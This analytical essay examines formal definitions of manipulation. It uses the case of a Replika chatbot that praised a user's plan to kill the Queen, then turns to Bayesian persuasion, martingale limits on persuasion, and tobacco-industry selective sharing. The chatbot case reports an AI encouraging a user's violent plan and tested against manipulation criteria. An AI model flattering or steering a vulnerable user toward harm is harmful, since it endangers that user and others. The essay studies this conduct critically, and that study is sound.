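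Intent means that, at step t, the influencer believes the target will believe a certain argument at step t + 1.

An influencer conceals an argument p relative to another argument q if the target believes that a chain of attacks or supports leads from p to q through at least one other argument, but doesn't believe that p attacks or supports q directly. For example, the chatbot's remark about training attacks the user's question, and the question attacks "that's very wise". The user believes in both attacks but sees no direct link from the remark to "that's very wise", so the remark is concealed relative to "that's very wise".

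Belief change requires an argument's strength for the target to cross a belief threshold, 0.3 in the example, in either direction between one step and the next. A dialogue is successful manipulation if belief change, intent and concealment all hold for at least one argument.

### The dialogue step by step

The strengths in this table are those of pu for the user.

| Step | Move | Strength of pu | Verdicts in the model |
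|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user asserts pu | 0.2 | The user is lying |
| 1 | The chatbot asserts w | 0.2 | The chatbot is lying; the user comes to believe w |
| 2 | The user asks why | 0.8 | The user is truthful; he comes to believe pu |
| 3 | The chatbot asserts tr | 0.4 | The chatbot bluffs, conceals tr, and intends the user to believe w |
| 4–5 | Both close the dialogue | 0.8 | The user believes w again: successful manipulation |

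At the start, the user disbelieves his own statement about his purpose. The example assumes that he believes w as soon as the chatbot asserts it, though the axioms don't imply this. Since he also believes that w supports pu, the support axiom makes him believe pu at step 2. His question then counts against w, so by step 3 he has stopped believing w, and his belief in pu falls to 0.4, which is still above the threshold. The chatbot's answer defeats the question, so he believes w again, and his belief in pu returns to 0.8.

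The paper's prose account of these steps swaps the agents in places. It attributes the "very wise" remark to the user instead of the chatbot, and near the end it has the chatbot, rather than the user, come to believe the remark. The labels on the arguments show which agent was meant.

The five numbers are only an illustration, because neither the paper nor the poster fully specifies the strength function behind them. The poster gives an add-and-subtract rule as an example, but this rule can produce values above 1, while the paper keeps strengths between 0 and 1. The rule does produce 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 under three assumptions that neither document states: each belief counts for 0.1, no strength falls below 0, and each new arrow takes effect one step late.

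The table tracks pu, but the verdict of manipulation is about w. The user's belief in pu changes between steps 1 and 2, before the chatbot has concealed anything, and the example lists no intention about pu. By the model's conditions, the chatbot therefore manipulates the user into believing that the idea is wise, but not into believing that he is meant to kill the Queen. This applies only to the second time he comes to believe the idea is wise. The first time, at step 1, the chatbot's remark was not part of a longer chain of arguments, so nothing was concealed. If he had accepted the remark without asking why, the exchange would not have met the model's conditions for manipulation. That seems backwards, because a target who never questions what he hears is easier to manipulate.

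The last step doesn't follow from the axioms either. At step 3 the user still believes that his question stands and that it attacks w, and nothing supports w. The attack axiom therefore makes him disbelieve w at step 4, but in the table he believes it. By step 5 the question is gone, but inertia would keep him disbelieving w. The model needs another axiom for defence, under which an argument recovers once something defeats its attacker, and the attack axiom needs an exception for attackers that are themselves under attack. Brännström and colleagues leave axioms for indirect support, attack and defence to future work, but their example already needs the one for defence.

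### What the court found about the user's beliefs

The example begins with a user who doesn't believe that his purpose is to kill the Queen. But Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, accepted that Chail had conceived the plan in early 2021 and had bought the crossbow on 9 November. He didn't join Replika until 2 December. Chail was also unlikely to be lying in this exchange, since he wrote in his journal that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai.

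If the user already believes pu before the first message, the chatbot's praise can strengthen that belief but can't move it across the threshold from below, which changes what the model can detect. Professor Blackwood, one of the psychiatrists in the case, thought that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Another, Dr Brown, thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement. Both opinions could be true even if the chatbot didn't give him the idea.

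To cover reinforcement, the belief-change condition would have to count any large enough rise in strength, whatever the starting value. A rise from 0.4 to 0.8 would then count as much as a rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The modeller would have to choose how large a rise is enough, but the threshold of 0.3 is also the modeller's choice, and the paper doesn't justify it.

### Introduce, withhold, maintain

Brännström and colleagues also describe a three-part strategy that an influencer could follow over many steps to change what a target believes about q.

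1. Introduce an argument p that attacks or supports q, and get the target to believe both p and the link.
2. Withhold an argument r that the target would accept as support for q, so that he never comes to believe r.
3. Keep this up until the target's belief about q changes.

The financial adviser who passes on only good news follows this strategy closely. Let q be the claim that his client's savings account is the better choice. Every week for six weeks, he tells her about a good quarter for the fund, which attacks q, and withholds a bad quarter, which she would take as support for q.

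As printed, however, the attack axiom would make the strategy fail, because it applies only if the target believes in no link of the form "r supports q". The client believes that a bad quarter for the fund would support keeping her savings where they are, but she doesn't know that there has been one. Her belief in this link alone blocks the axiom, so no amount of good news would change her mind. The obvious repair is to let a support block the axiom only if the target believes both the link and the supporting argument. The axiom's English wording, "no support for q is believed", can be read this way.

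In the second part of the strategy, to "conceal" an argument means to keep it from the target altogether. The definition of concealment instead requires the target to believe in every link from the concealed argument to the conclusion. The two senses give very different results for the adviser and for an honest teacher.

### A theorem proved through a lemma

A maths teacher has a pupil who thinks that the square root of 2 must be a fraction. She first shows him that the square of an odd number is always odd (p). From this she derives a lemma, or intermediate result, that a whole number with an even square must itself be even (m). Then she proves the theorem that the square root of 2 is not a fraction (q). If it were a fraction in lowest terms, the lemma would make both the top and the bottom even, so the fraction could be reduced, which is a contradiction. Every step is true, and she writes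 all of them on the board.

In the model, the claim about odd squares (p) supports the lemma (m), which supports the theorem about the square root of 2 (q). If the pupil accepts p and both links, and has no counterargument of his own, then by the support axiom he believes the lemma at the next step and the theorem at the step after that. This meets the belief change condition, because he previously disbelieved the theorem. The teacher meets the intent condition because, before the last step, she believed that he was about to accept the theorem. She has also concealed p relative to q, because the pupil sees that p bears on the lemma and that the lemma bears on the theorem, but not that p bears directly on the theorem. Since all three conditions are met, the model classifies her as a manipulator.

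A defender of the model could reply that a pupil who understands the proof does see that the fact about odd squares supports the theorem, by way of the lemma. The model has no rule that would give the pupil this belief, though Brännström and colleagues mention one, a "transitive closure" of believed links, as future work. Under that rule, targets would believe in a direct link whenever they believed in the whole chain. This would clear the teacher, but it would also make concealment in the model's sense impossible, because concealment requires a target who believes in the chain and not in the direct link.

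The same problem arises outside mathematics, whenever someone questions a claim and gets an answer. The answer attacks the question and the question attacks the claim, which makes a chain of three arguments. The chatbot's "concealed" argument was a reply of this kind, given openly to a question the user had asked. A doctor who explains why she recommends an operation conceals her explanation in the same sense.

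The adviser conceals nothing by this definition, because his client takes a good quarter as direct support for the claim that the fund will beat her savings account, with no argument in between. He does hide the bad news, his selection rule and his commission, but none of these is part of a chain that she believes in. The maths teacher therefore counts as a manipulator and the adviser doesn't. The adviser would count as one too if the modeller inserted an extra argument, such as "the fund has good managers", between the good quarter and the conclusion. Whether he is a manipulator shouldn't depend on how finely somebody divides up his reasoning.

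The authors' strategy probably already contains the best repair. An influencer would conceal something if she keeps from the target an argument that she believes and that he would count against the conclusion she is leading him to. The adviser meets this condition every week. The maths teacher never does, and neither does the physics teacher, since her pupil can ask for any test he likes. The condition would still not settle how much an influencer has to volunteer. Few teachers mention every anomalous measurement in the history of their subject, and some pupils would count such measurements as evidence against what they are taught.

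Another option is to require that the influencer's aim be hidden. Brännström, Dignum and Nieves (2023) model conversations with a hidden aim, in which one agent wants information that it believes a person is unwilling to share. The agent steers the conversation through related topics and puts off the real one until the person seems willing to talk about it. Under this requirement, a teacher who says at the outset what she is going to prove would not count as manipulative. But, as with KBE, neither would the adviser as soon as his client guessed his aim.

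The choice matters because the other two conditions, an aim and a change in belief, can't separate manipulation from persuasion. *Strategic argumentation dialogues for persuasion* presents a framework that models the target's beliefs and concerns, since these determine which arguments will work. A system that uses such a model to change someone's mind has an aim and, if it succeeds, changes a belief. It can therefore meet both conditions, and it counts as persuasion rather than manipulation only if it doesn't also meet the concealment condition.

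### Expecting a belief and aiming at it

The model's intent condition treats a foreseen effect as an intended one. For example, a doctor might tell an anxious patient that she is sending him for a biopsy, knowing he'll conclude he has cancer however she puts it, and wishing he wouldn't. In the model, she intends him to believe this because she believes he will at the next step.

The condition also fails to cover people who do have a plan. A fraudster who sends the same email to ten thousand strangers doesn't expect any particular one to believe him. So under the model, he has no intent toward any recipient, even those who fall for it.

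A separate operator for what an agent is trying to bring about, roughly like KBE's operator for deliberate effects, would handle both cases. In practice, one could ask what the influencer would do if the message failed to produce the belief. The doctor would be relieved, while the fraudster would try another message.

In the example, intent also covers only the next step. But on his first call, the adviser expects his client to believe in the fund after six calls, not by the second. The notation could handle this if it allowed the intended belief to come at any later step, which the strategy of introducing, withholding and maintaining requires anyway.

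### Crossing the threshold in one step

The paper is about gradual influence, but its belief-change condition compares only two neighbouring steps. In the worked example, the belief that matters most jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 after a single compliment. When the change is gradual, only one move meets the condition. Suppose a target's strength for a claim goes 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31. By this condition, only the last move changes his belief. If the influencer concealed things in the first four moves but was entirely open in the last, the three conditions would never all hold at once.

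A patient influencer might move the target from disbelief to belief without any step counting as a belief change. The definition requires a strength below 0.3 followed directly by one above 0.3. If the strength goes from 0.28 to 0.30 to 0.32, neither step counts, because the first ends exactly at the threshold and the second starts there.

Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, avoid this gap. They count a crossing whenever an argument is below the threshold before a change and at or above it afterwards, or the reverse. Over a whole dialogue, they call an argument "safe" if it stays at or above the threshold throughout, "live" if it ends there, and "oscillating" if it crosses at least once. The user's belief in pu is live but not safe, and it crosses once. With a threshold of 0.5, the same five numbers would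 cross three times, so a modest change in the threshold can make a belief that changed once look like one that wavered.

Their framework leaves out agents' beliefs and intentions, so it can supply only the belief-change part of a definition. A better condition for gradual manipulation would measure how much of the change in the target's belief, from the start of the dialogue to the end, would remain without the influencer's concealed moves. In the adviser's case, none of the change would remain, because the bad news he withheld would have cancelled out the good.

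### Telling someone that his purpose is to live

The definition doesn't require falsehood, so it can in principle cover an influencer who misleads people with true statements. But it also doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, whether the arguments are good, or whether the target would endorse the change. It therefore relies on the concealment condition to avoid classifying honest people as manipulators, and that condition, as defined, can't exclude them.

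According to the court record, Chail told the chatbot on 11 December that he would probably die carrying out his purpose. It replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told the police that he remembered this remark while hiding in the castle grounds, and that it was why he walked up to the officer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that Chail abandoned his plan because he remembered the remark.

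Suppose Chail had asked why his purpose was to live, the chatbot had mentioned his family, and this had won him over. The dialogue would have the same structure as the one about assassination, with a claim, a question that attacks it, and an answer that attacks the question. If we also gave the chatbot the same expectations as in the original example, the model would again classify the dialogue as successful manipulation, because nothing in the model distinguishes encouraging someone to kill from talking him out of it.

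An open answer to a sincere question isn't manipulation, though some philosophers would accept that a person can manipulate someone for his own good. An endorsement condition would help, because Chail could look back and approve of one change and not the other, but it wouldn't be enough by itself, since people sometimes approve of having been tricked. The repaired concealment condition would do better in the imagined case, provided that the chatbot wasn't holding back anything that Chail would have counted as a reason against living.

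### The trajectory as an explanation

Brännström and colleagues present the belief trajectory, the sequence of both agents' belief states, as an explanation of the verdict. With the trajectory, unlike with a bare yes or no, someone who disagrees with the verdict on the chatbot can find the step where the model goes wrong, as with the missing axiom for defence, or the belief that the court record contradicts.

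However, the trajectory is only as reliable as the beliefs that go into it, and those beliefs, unlike the arguments, can't be observed. In the example, the modellers decided that the chatbot disbelieved "that's very wise", had no opinion about whether the user was well trained, and expected him to change his mind. Nothing in the four messages shows any of this. If we remove only the chatbot's expectations about the user, the intent condition fails and the same conversation no longer counts as manipulation.

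Brännström and colleagues hope to automate the analysis of beliefs in collections of real dialogues, which would require a way to estimate these hidden states. Brännström's university web page, *Andreas Brännström*, doesn't list a longer version of the three-page paper. It does list his 2025 doctoral thesis on formal verification in human-agent interaction, and a workshop paper with Nieves from the same year about social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away information. The intent condition may be easier to test in social engineering, because investigators who catch a fraudster sometimes find his script.

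## A prosecutor and a judge: how far an informed target can be moved

A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law obliges him to report everything he finds. The judge knows that he planned the investigation to make a conviction as likely as possible. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that he can get her to convict 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent of them are innocent.

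The judge is an informed target, unlike the financial adviser's client, who didn't know how the adviser picked the news. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and the targets in these models understand how the information is produced and respond to it rationally. The design of the investigation takes the place of the selection rule. Since the prosecutor hides nothing, the model shows how far an influencer can get just by choosing what evidence to produce.

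### The investigation that convicts most often

The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor scores 1 for any conviction. The judge therefore convicts if her credence in guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she does what the prosecutor prefers, so she convicts.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge's probability of guilt for each defendant stays at 0.3, and the judge acquits everybody. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would give the prosecutor 30 convictions. His best choice is an imperfect test that comes out positive for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent defendants.

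| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's credence in guilt | 0.5 | 0 |
| Verdict | convict | acquit |

Half of the 60 defendants with a positive result are guilty, so the judge's credence rises to exactly 0.5 and she convicts. In her view, the odds of guilt start at 3 to 7, and a positive result, which has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, raises them to 1 to 1.

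No other design produces more convictions. Suppose the judge convicts in a share q of cases. Her credence is at least 0.5 in each of them, so her average credence over all cases is at least 0.5q. That average must be 0.3, for a reason given below, so q can't exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove a converse: if a set of possible later credences averages out to the present one, some investigation will produce it. So Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the prosecutor.

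The test leaves the judge no better or worse off. If she acquitted everybody, she would be right about 70 defendants, and with the test she is also right about 70 (30 guilty and 40 innocent). The 30 innocent people she convicts are harmed, but they aren't the target of the persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its targets in real life, limited rationality may be the cause.

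### Why her average credence cannot move

The average has to stay at 0.3 because of how Bayes' rule works. Let H be the claim that the defendant is guilty.

1. Before a message arrives, list every message that could come, counting silence as one of them. Exactly one will arrive.
2. After message m, the judge's credence in H is P(H and m) ÷ P(m).
3. To find the average, multiply each of these credences by the probability of its message, P(m). This leaves P(H and m).
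4. Add up the results for all the messages. The sum covers every way in which H could be true, sorted by message, so it equals P(H), her present credence.

For the blurred test, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

The same argument applies to a second message, starting from the credence she held after the first. Her expected credence therefore stays the same however many messages she receives and whatever the size of the steps. Mathematicians call such a sequence of credences a martingale. Gradual influence thus has no special power over a target like this.

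Brännström and colleagues, who modeled the crossbow dialogue, treat manipulation as influence in a predictable direction. An informed target can't expect her credence to rise or fall on average. She can still think a rise is likely, as long as the possible fall is large enough to balance it. For example, a test could raise the judge's credence from 0.3 to 0.301 with a probability of 99.7 percent and otherwise lower it to 0.

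The physics teacher can predict which way her pupil will move, because she knows what the demonstrations will show, but the adviser can predict this about his client too. Predictability for the influencer therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases. A better test would be whether a bystander could predict the change if he knew the selection rule but shared the target's credence in the claim. A bystander who gives the fund a credence of 0.2, and knows that the adviser passes on only good news, can foresee that the client's credence will rise with every call. A bystander who shares the pupil's view of falling bodies can't foresee that the pupil will give it up, because he expects the demonstrations to support it.

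This test isn't sufficient for manipulation. A pupil who overreacted to honest evidence would also move in a direction the bystander could predict, even though nobody had manipulated him. The definition would need to add that the influencer relies on the target's error.

### Two limits on a patient influencer

The martingale property limits how often an influencer can bring an informed target to a high credence. Say she starts at p and stops listening as soon as she reaches x. Stopping doesn't affect the average, because her credence then simply stays where it is. If q is her chance of getting there, she ends at x or higher with probability q and at 0 or higher otherwise, so her average final credence is at least q × x. The average is p, so:

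chance of ever reaching credence x ≤ p ÷ x

The judge's belief starts at 0.3, so the chance that it ever reaches 0.5 is at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The prosecutor achieves this chance with one test, and even a thousand tests could not raise it. The chance that her belief ever reaches 0.9 is at most one third. The adviser's client went from 0.2 to 0.94 in six calls, but an informed client would have had at most a 21 percent chance of ever reaching 0.94.

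A second limit applies when the claim is false. Suppose an informed target starts at even odds, and imagine 990 cases in which the claim is true and 990 in which it is false. Among the cases in which she reaches a credence of 99 percent, true claims must outnumber false ones by at least 99 to 1, or her credence would be too high. At most 990 true cases can get there, so at most 10 false ones can, which is 1 in 99. In general:

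chance of ever reaching odds c, if the claim is false ≤ starting odds ÷ c

The prosecutor reaches this limit too. The judge starts with odds of guilt of 3 to 7 and convicts if they reach 1 to 1, so no investigation could get her to convict more than three in seven of the innocent defendants.

Both limits apply to a single target and a single claim. An influencer who told the same falsehood to ten thousand informed targets, all starting at even odds, might still raise roughly a hundred of them to 99 percent confidence in it.

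### Whose probabilities these are

The first limit uses the target's own probabilities, so it describes what the judge should expect given her credence of 0.3. It matches what happens in court only if 30 percent of defendants are guilty. If half were guilty and she still started at 0.3, the same test would lead her to convict about 71 percent of defendants. Similarly, a pupil who has a credence of 0.1 that heavy and light bodies fall together should expect only about a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 0.99. His teacher can be nearly certain that he will reach it, because she knows that the claim is true.

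The second limit holds whether or not the target's starting credence is accurate. In the imagined cases above, changing the number of true claims wouldn't affect what happens when the claim is false. But the target must know how probable each message would be if the claim were false, which requires knowing the selection rule. Someone who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with him, but not how strongly, may not know enough.

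The client's odds that the adviser's fund is better than her savings account went from 1:4 to 16:1. If the fund is no better, an informed client who started at 1:4 would have at most a 1 in 64 chance of ever reaching 16:1. Because this client takes the adviser's reports at face value, he can get her there every time, as long as each week brings one piece of good news. If far more than 1 in 64 clients end up this confident in bad funds, they must be misjudging how the news reaches them.

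Neither limit makes it harder to teach someone the truth. If the claim is true, enough good tests will bring almost any informed target close to certainty, unless she starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.

### Why hiding the test would not help him

Even a prosecutor who wants to mislead the judge can do better by telling her how he designed the test. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) compares this open procedure with "covert signalling", in which the influencer doesn't reveal the rule and the target has to work it out. If the judge convicted on a positive result without knowing the test's design, the prosecutor would choose a test that is positive for everyone. She can foresee this, so she would ignore positive results and acquit all 100 defendants. He would lose all 60 of the convictions he gets under the open procedure.

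Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that an influencer who publicly commits to a rule gains at least as much as in any other communication game. Hiding the rule therefore helps the influencer only if the target guesses the rule wrong.

The model assumes that the prosecutor can't suppress a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this for prosecutors by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that withholding material evidence favourable to the accused violates due process. They also mention clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling patients. The assumption matters less than it seems to, because the prosecutor gains nothing by staying silent if the judge knows which test he ran and can verify anything he reports. She can take his silence to mean that the result was unfavourable to him. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli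 and Stewart, 2025) also drops the requirement that she know which test he ran. He gathers evidence in private, and she doesn't know how many experiments he could have done. Under general conditions, he still does as well as if he had committed himself.

### Does he manipulate her?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a target who knows that the influencer acts "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". They probably use "manipulating" loosely, but the prosecutor is also hard to classify under a stricter definition.

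The case for saying no is that the prosecutor tells no lies, hides nothing and leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, supports this answer. He defines "rational manipulation" as trying to persuade someone of a thesis one sincerely believes while deliberately withholding a true fact, out of concern that it would mislead them, when they have no compelling reason to expect this. Breakey notes that people expect salespeople and political advocates to give only their own side, so their audiences can discount what they hear or look elsewhere. The prosecutor withholds no fact he knows, and the judge fully understands his role. The prosecutor also passes Breakey's "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it works only without the target's understanding and consent. Breakey doesn't claim that everything outside his definition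 is permissible.

Breakey's account is also useful for gradual influence. A persuader with only a few minutes can fairly say she used them for her best points. Breakey thinks this excuse no longer holds in long or repeated exchanges, so it might cover the adviser's first call but hardly his sixth. Even if the adviser replies that everyone knows advisers sell things, Breakey holds that manipulation remains possible when the two sides have conflicting expectations, and the client didn't know about the commission. Strictly, though, the definition covers only an adviser who believes in the fund and thinks the bad news would mislead the client, not one who just wants the money.

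The prosecutor arguably manipulates the judge, because he chose this test for the convictions it would bring. He could have ordered one that identified the guilty, but the one he chose also leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people. His choice seems to fit Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, whether hidden or open.

Klenk's account doesn't fit the prosecutor perfectly. On that account, a manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it revealed no reasons. The prosecutor wouldn't, since a rational judge would ignore a worthless test. He has to give her a real reason to convict, and he gives her the weakest one that will do. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk has since replaced the term "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" misleadingly suggests that manipulators are lazy. The central question there is whether the aim of revealing reasons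 explains the influencer's choice. The prosecutor's aim of getting convictions explains his choice better, although revealing some reasons is part of how he gets them.

Other accounts that link manipulation to reasons leave open whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Massimo Renzo, who takes manipulation to involve intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons. The judge responds flawlessly to the reasons she has, but the prosecutor has made sure she doesn't get better ones. The encyclopedia also raises the worry that accurate information may be manipulative merely because of how someone selected it.

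Both answers could be right. Klenk points out that his account covers acting manipulatively, not being manipulated. The prosecutor can act manipulatively, by designing evidence without caring whether it leads to just verdicts, without the judge being a victim of manipulation. She knows how much weight the result deserves, and she does no worse than she would have without him.

Unlike the pupil, the judge can't ask for any test she likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that after a positive result she would benefit from even a small amount of further information. If she could order a second test that is right two times in three, her belief that the defendant is guilty would move from 0.5 to either two thirds or one third, and she would convict only 30 of the 60 defendants instead of all of them. A prosecutor who expected this would design his own test differently. His power comes from controlling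 which tests anyone runs, and a definition of manipulation based on concealment doesn't cover that.

### When the facts change or the judge reasons badly

The martingale property concerns a fixed fact, such as whether the defendant is guilty. Ely (2017), in *Beeps*, studies an influencer who privately watches a changing situation and sends messages over time to a target who acts in every period. Suppose emails reach the target's computer at random, one an hour on average, and the influencer has a beep announce each with a probability of one half. Using the method in Ely's online appendix, the target's credence that an email is waiting should be 0.39 after an hour without a beep. If the influencer never used beeps, it would be 0.63. The influencer can slow the rise in her credence for as long as nothing beeps. But if she hears a beep, her credence jumps to 1, and her average credence across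 both cases is still 0.63. That average changes because emails arrive, and the influencer's choice of beeps can't alter it.

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Persuading while Learning*, consider an influencer who learns the truth gradually while she tries to get someone to adopt a product. Her own credence is then a martingale too, so she can't expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average.

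Targets who reason badly lose some of the protection the judge has. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to many mistaken ways of updating, and examines when persuasion harms the target. For example, a judge might forget how rare guilt is as soon as she hears any evidence, and treat every case as if it had started at even odds. A test that is positive for everyone would leave her belief in guilt at 0.5. She would convict all 100 defendants and judge 30 of them correctly, when with no evidence she would have judged 70 correctly.

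An influencer can also gain by persuading such targets in steps. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that earlier work on mistaken updating, including de Clippel and Zhang's, allowed the influencer only one experiment. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a "conservative" target, whose new credence lies between her old one and the one that Bayes' rule requires. A sequence of messages never helps the influencer against a Bayesian target, but they show that it often helps against a conservative one.

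Suppose the judge always moves her belief exactly halfway to where a Bayesian judge's would go. To raise her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a result that would take a Bayesian judge to 0.7, and with one test he can produce such a result for at most 43 percent of defendants. The test is negative only for innocent people. After a negative result, a Bayesian judge would drop to 0, and no later test could raise her belief again. The conservative judge drops only to 0.15, so the prosecutor can try again with a stricter test. Out of every thousand defendants, the second attempt adds about 18 convictions, all of people the first test had already shown to be innocent.

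## An industry that publicises only favourable studies: selection and repetition

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, printed an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Some months later, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital found that painting mice with cigarette tar gave them malignant tumours. The heads of six American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, and at a meeting in December 1953 they agreed to respond to the scientific findings with science of their own. In 1954 their new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, led by the geneticist C. C. Little, sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest. The companies' own research had already linked smoking to various health risks.

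Much of the research in the tobacco industry's pamphlets came from scientists with no connection to tobacco companies, as an article in Zócalo Public Square points out, so the industry had little need to invent evidence. In a US National Academies publication, the epidemiologist David Michaels describes an industry newsletter for physicians and researchers with stories such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men".

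The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway reconstructed the campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) from documents that came out in lawsuits, and they argue that it delayed regulation. History alone can't easily show this, because smoking was a deep-rooted habit, even among doctors, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money, both of which could also have delayed regulation. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018; final version in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, 2020), therefore isolated the effect of the propaganda in a computer simulation.

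### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

The scientists in the model choose between two actions, A and B, which could stand for an old medical treatment and a new one. They know that A works half the time, but they don't know whether B works a little more often, say 55 percent of the time, or a little less often, say 45 percent. B in fact works more often.

Each round has four steps:

1. Every scientist whose credence in B's superiority is above 0.5 tries B a fixed number of times. The others use A, which teaches them nothing about B.
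2. The scientists update by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.
3. The policymakers, who do no research and start with credences below 0.5, update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. The propagandist looks through all the scientists' results, picks those in which B failed more often than it worked, and passes only those on to every policymaker.

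The last step is the "selective sharing" version of the strategy. A run ends when all the scientists have either given up on B or become at least 99 percent sure of it. Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the number of trials per study from 1 to 1,000, and B's success rate from 0.51 to 0.7. They ran each setting 1,000 times and left out the runs, at most 10 percent, in which the scientists themselves settled on the wrong theory.

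Without the propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. When the propagandist was present, under many settings, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood, even though nobody had falsified a result or failed to publish one.

Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war over the policymakers' beliefs, and the two sides can be compared in log-odds. In one set of runs, 20 scientists in a ring tried B ten times a round each, with a success rate of 0.55. A study of this size has fewer than five successes about 26 percent of the time. When all 20 scientists are testing B, the propagandist therefore has about five misleading studies to pass on each round. Together they lower a policymaker's log-odds for B by about 3.2 on average, while each scientist she listens to raises them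 by about 0.2. She has to listen to at least 16 of the 20 for her belief to move towards the truth on average. This fits the simulations, in which policymakers did better the more scientists they consulted.

The propagandist depends on small studies. About 13 percent of studies would mislead if each had 100 trials instead of ten, and fewer than one in a thousand would if each had 1,000. In the simulations, he had almost no influence once the studies were large enough. He also had less success when B was much better than A.

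Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, though. If policymakers still listen to the same number of them, the newcomers mainly give the propagandist more results to choose from. Slow agreement among scientists can also do harm, because while the propagandist influences policymakers more than the scientists do, every further round of debate takes the policymakers further from the truth. In earlier models of this type, Kevin Zollman had found that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues are often more reliable, because they agree more slowly and so don't settle too early on a wrong theory.

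### Paying for research, and reporting it fairly

In the other version of the strategy, "biased production", the propagandist runs his own studies of B, using the same methods as the scientists, and publishes only those that come out against it. If he can afford 1,000 trials, a single large study will almost certainly favour B and leave him with nothing to publish. But if he calls each trial a separate study, about 450 of them will be failures, and he can publish only those.

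Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the more effective of the two methods, especially when many scientists run small studies of a difficult question. It is also cheaper and harder to detect. A definition of manipulation that covers only interference with research would therefore miss the method that is often more effective.

An industry can also fund sound research on a convenient topic. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, which helped the companies blame something other than cigarettes. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn 2025) analyses this technique, in which the research is accurate and often of high quality but still misleads people on important matters. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns of similar tactics concerning the harms of social media, search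 engines and AI. Technology companies restrict outsiders' access to data and don't have to share what their own researchers find, which would make biased production easy.

Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side every round and is the policymakers' only source. The policymakers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. At many settings they also did substantially worse than when the journalist picked two results at random.

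The simulations show that the tobacco strategy could have worked, but Weatherall and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that it did. Schöppl, in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, sees limitations in such models and instead models scientists who exchange arguments. One type of industry influence steers the scientists towards uninformative experiments, and another filters private research and releases only misleading results. Schöppl finds the threat plausible even under very optimistic assumptions about the scientists.

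### The same messages, two targets

Weatherall and colleagues stress that their policymakers update rationally on all the evidence available to them. That description is generous because the policymakers, like the financial adviser's client, take each item at face value and ignore how the sender chose it. A smaller example with only one sender and one target shows more clearly how much this matters.

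Suppose the claim is that cigarettes cause cancer. Every round produces two independent data points. Each supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false. The industry sees both points and reports one. It reports a point against the claim whenever there is one, and a point in favour only if both support it.

If the claim is true, both data points in a round support it with probability 9/25. In the other 16/25 of rounds, at least one point goes against the claim, and the industry reports such a point. So 64 percent of its reports go against a true claim, although only 40 percent of the data points do.

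A naive target thinks that the industry reports a random data point, so she gives a report against the claim a likelihood ratio of (2/5)/(3/5), or 2/3. An informed target knows the selection rule. She works out that the industry would find at least one data point against the claim in 16/25 of rounds if the claim were true and in 21/25 if it were false, so her ratio is 16/21. The industry reports in favour of the claim only when both data points support it, which has a probability of 9/25 if the claim is true and 4/25 if it is false.

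| | Naive target | Informed target |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a report against the claim | 2/3 | 16/21 |
| Change in log-odds | −0.405 | −0.272 |
| Likelihood ratio of a report for the claim | 3/2 | 9/4 |
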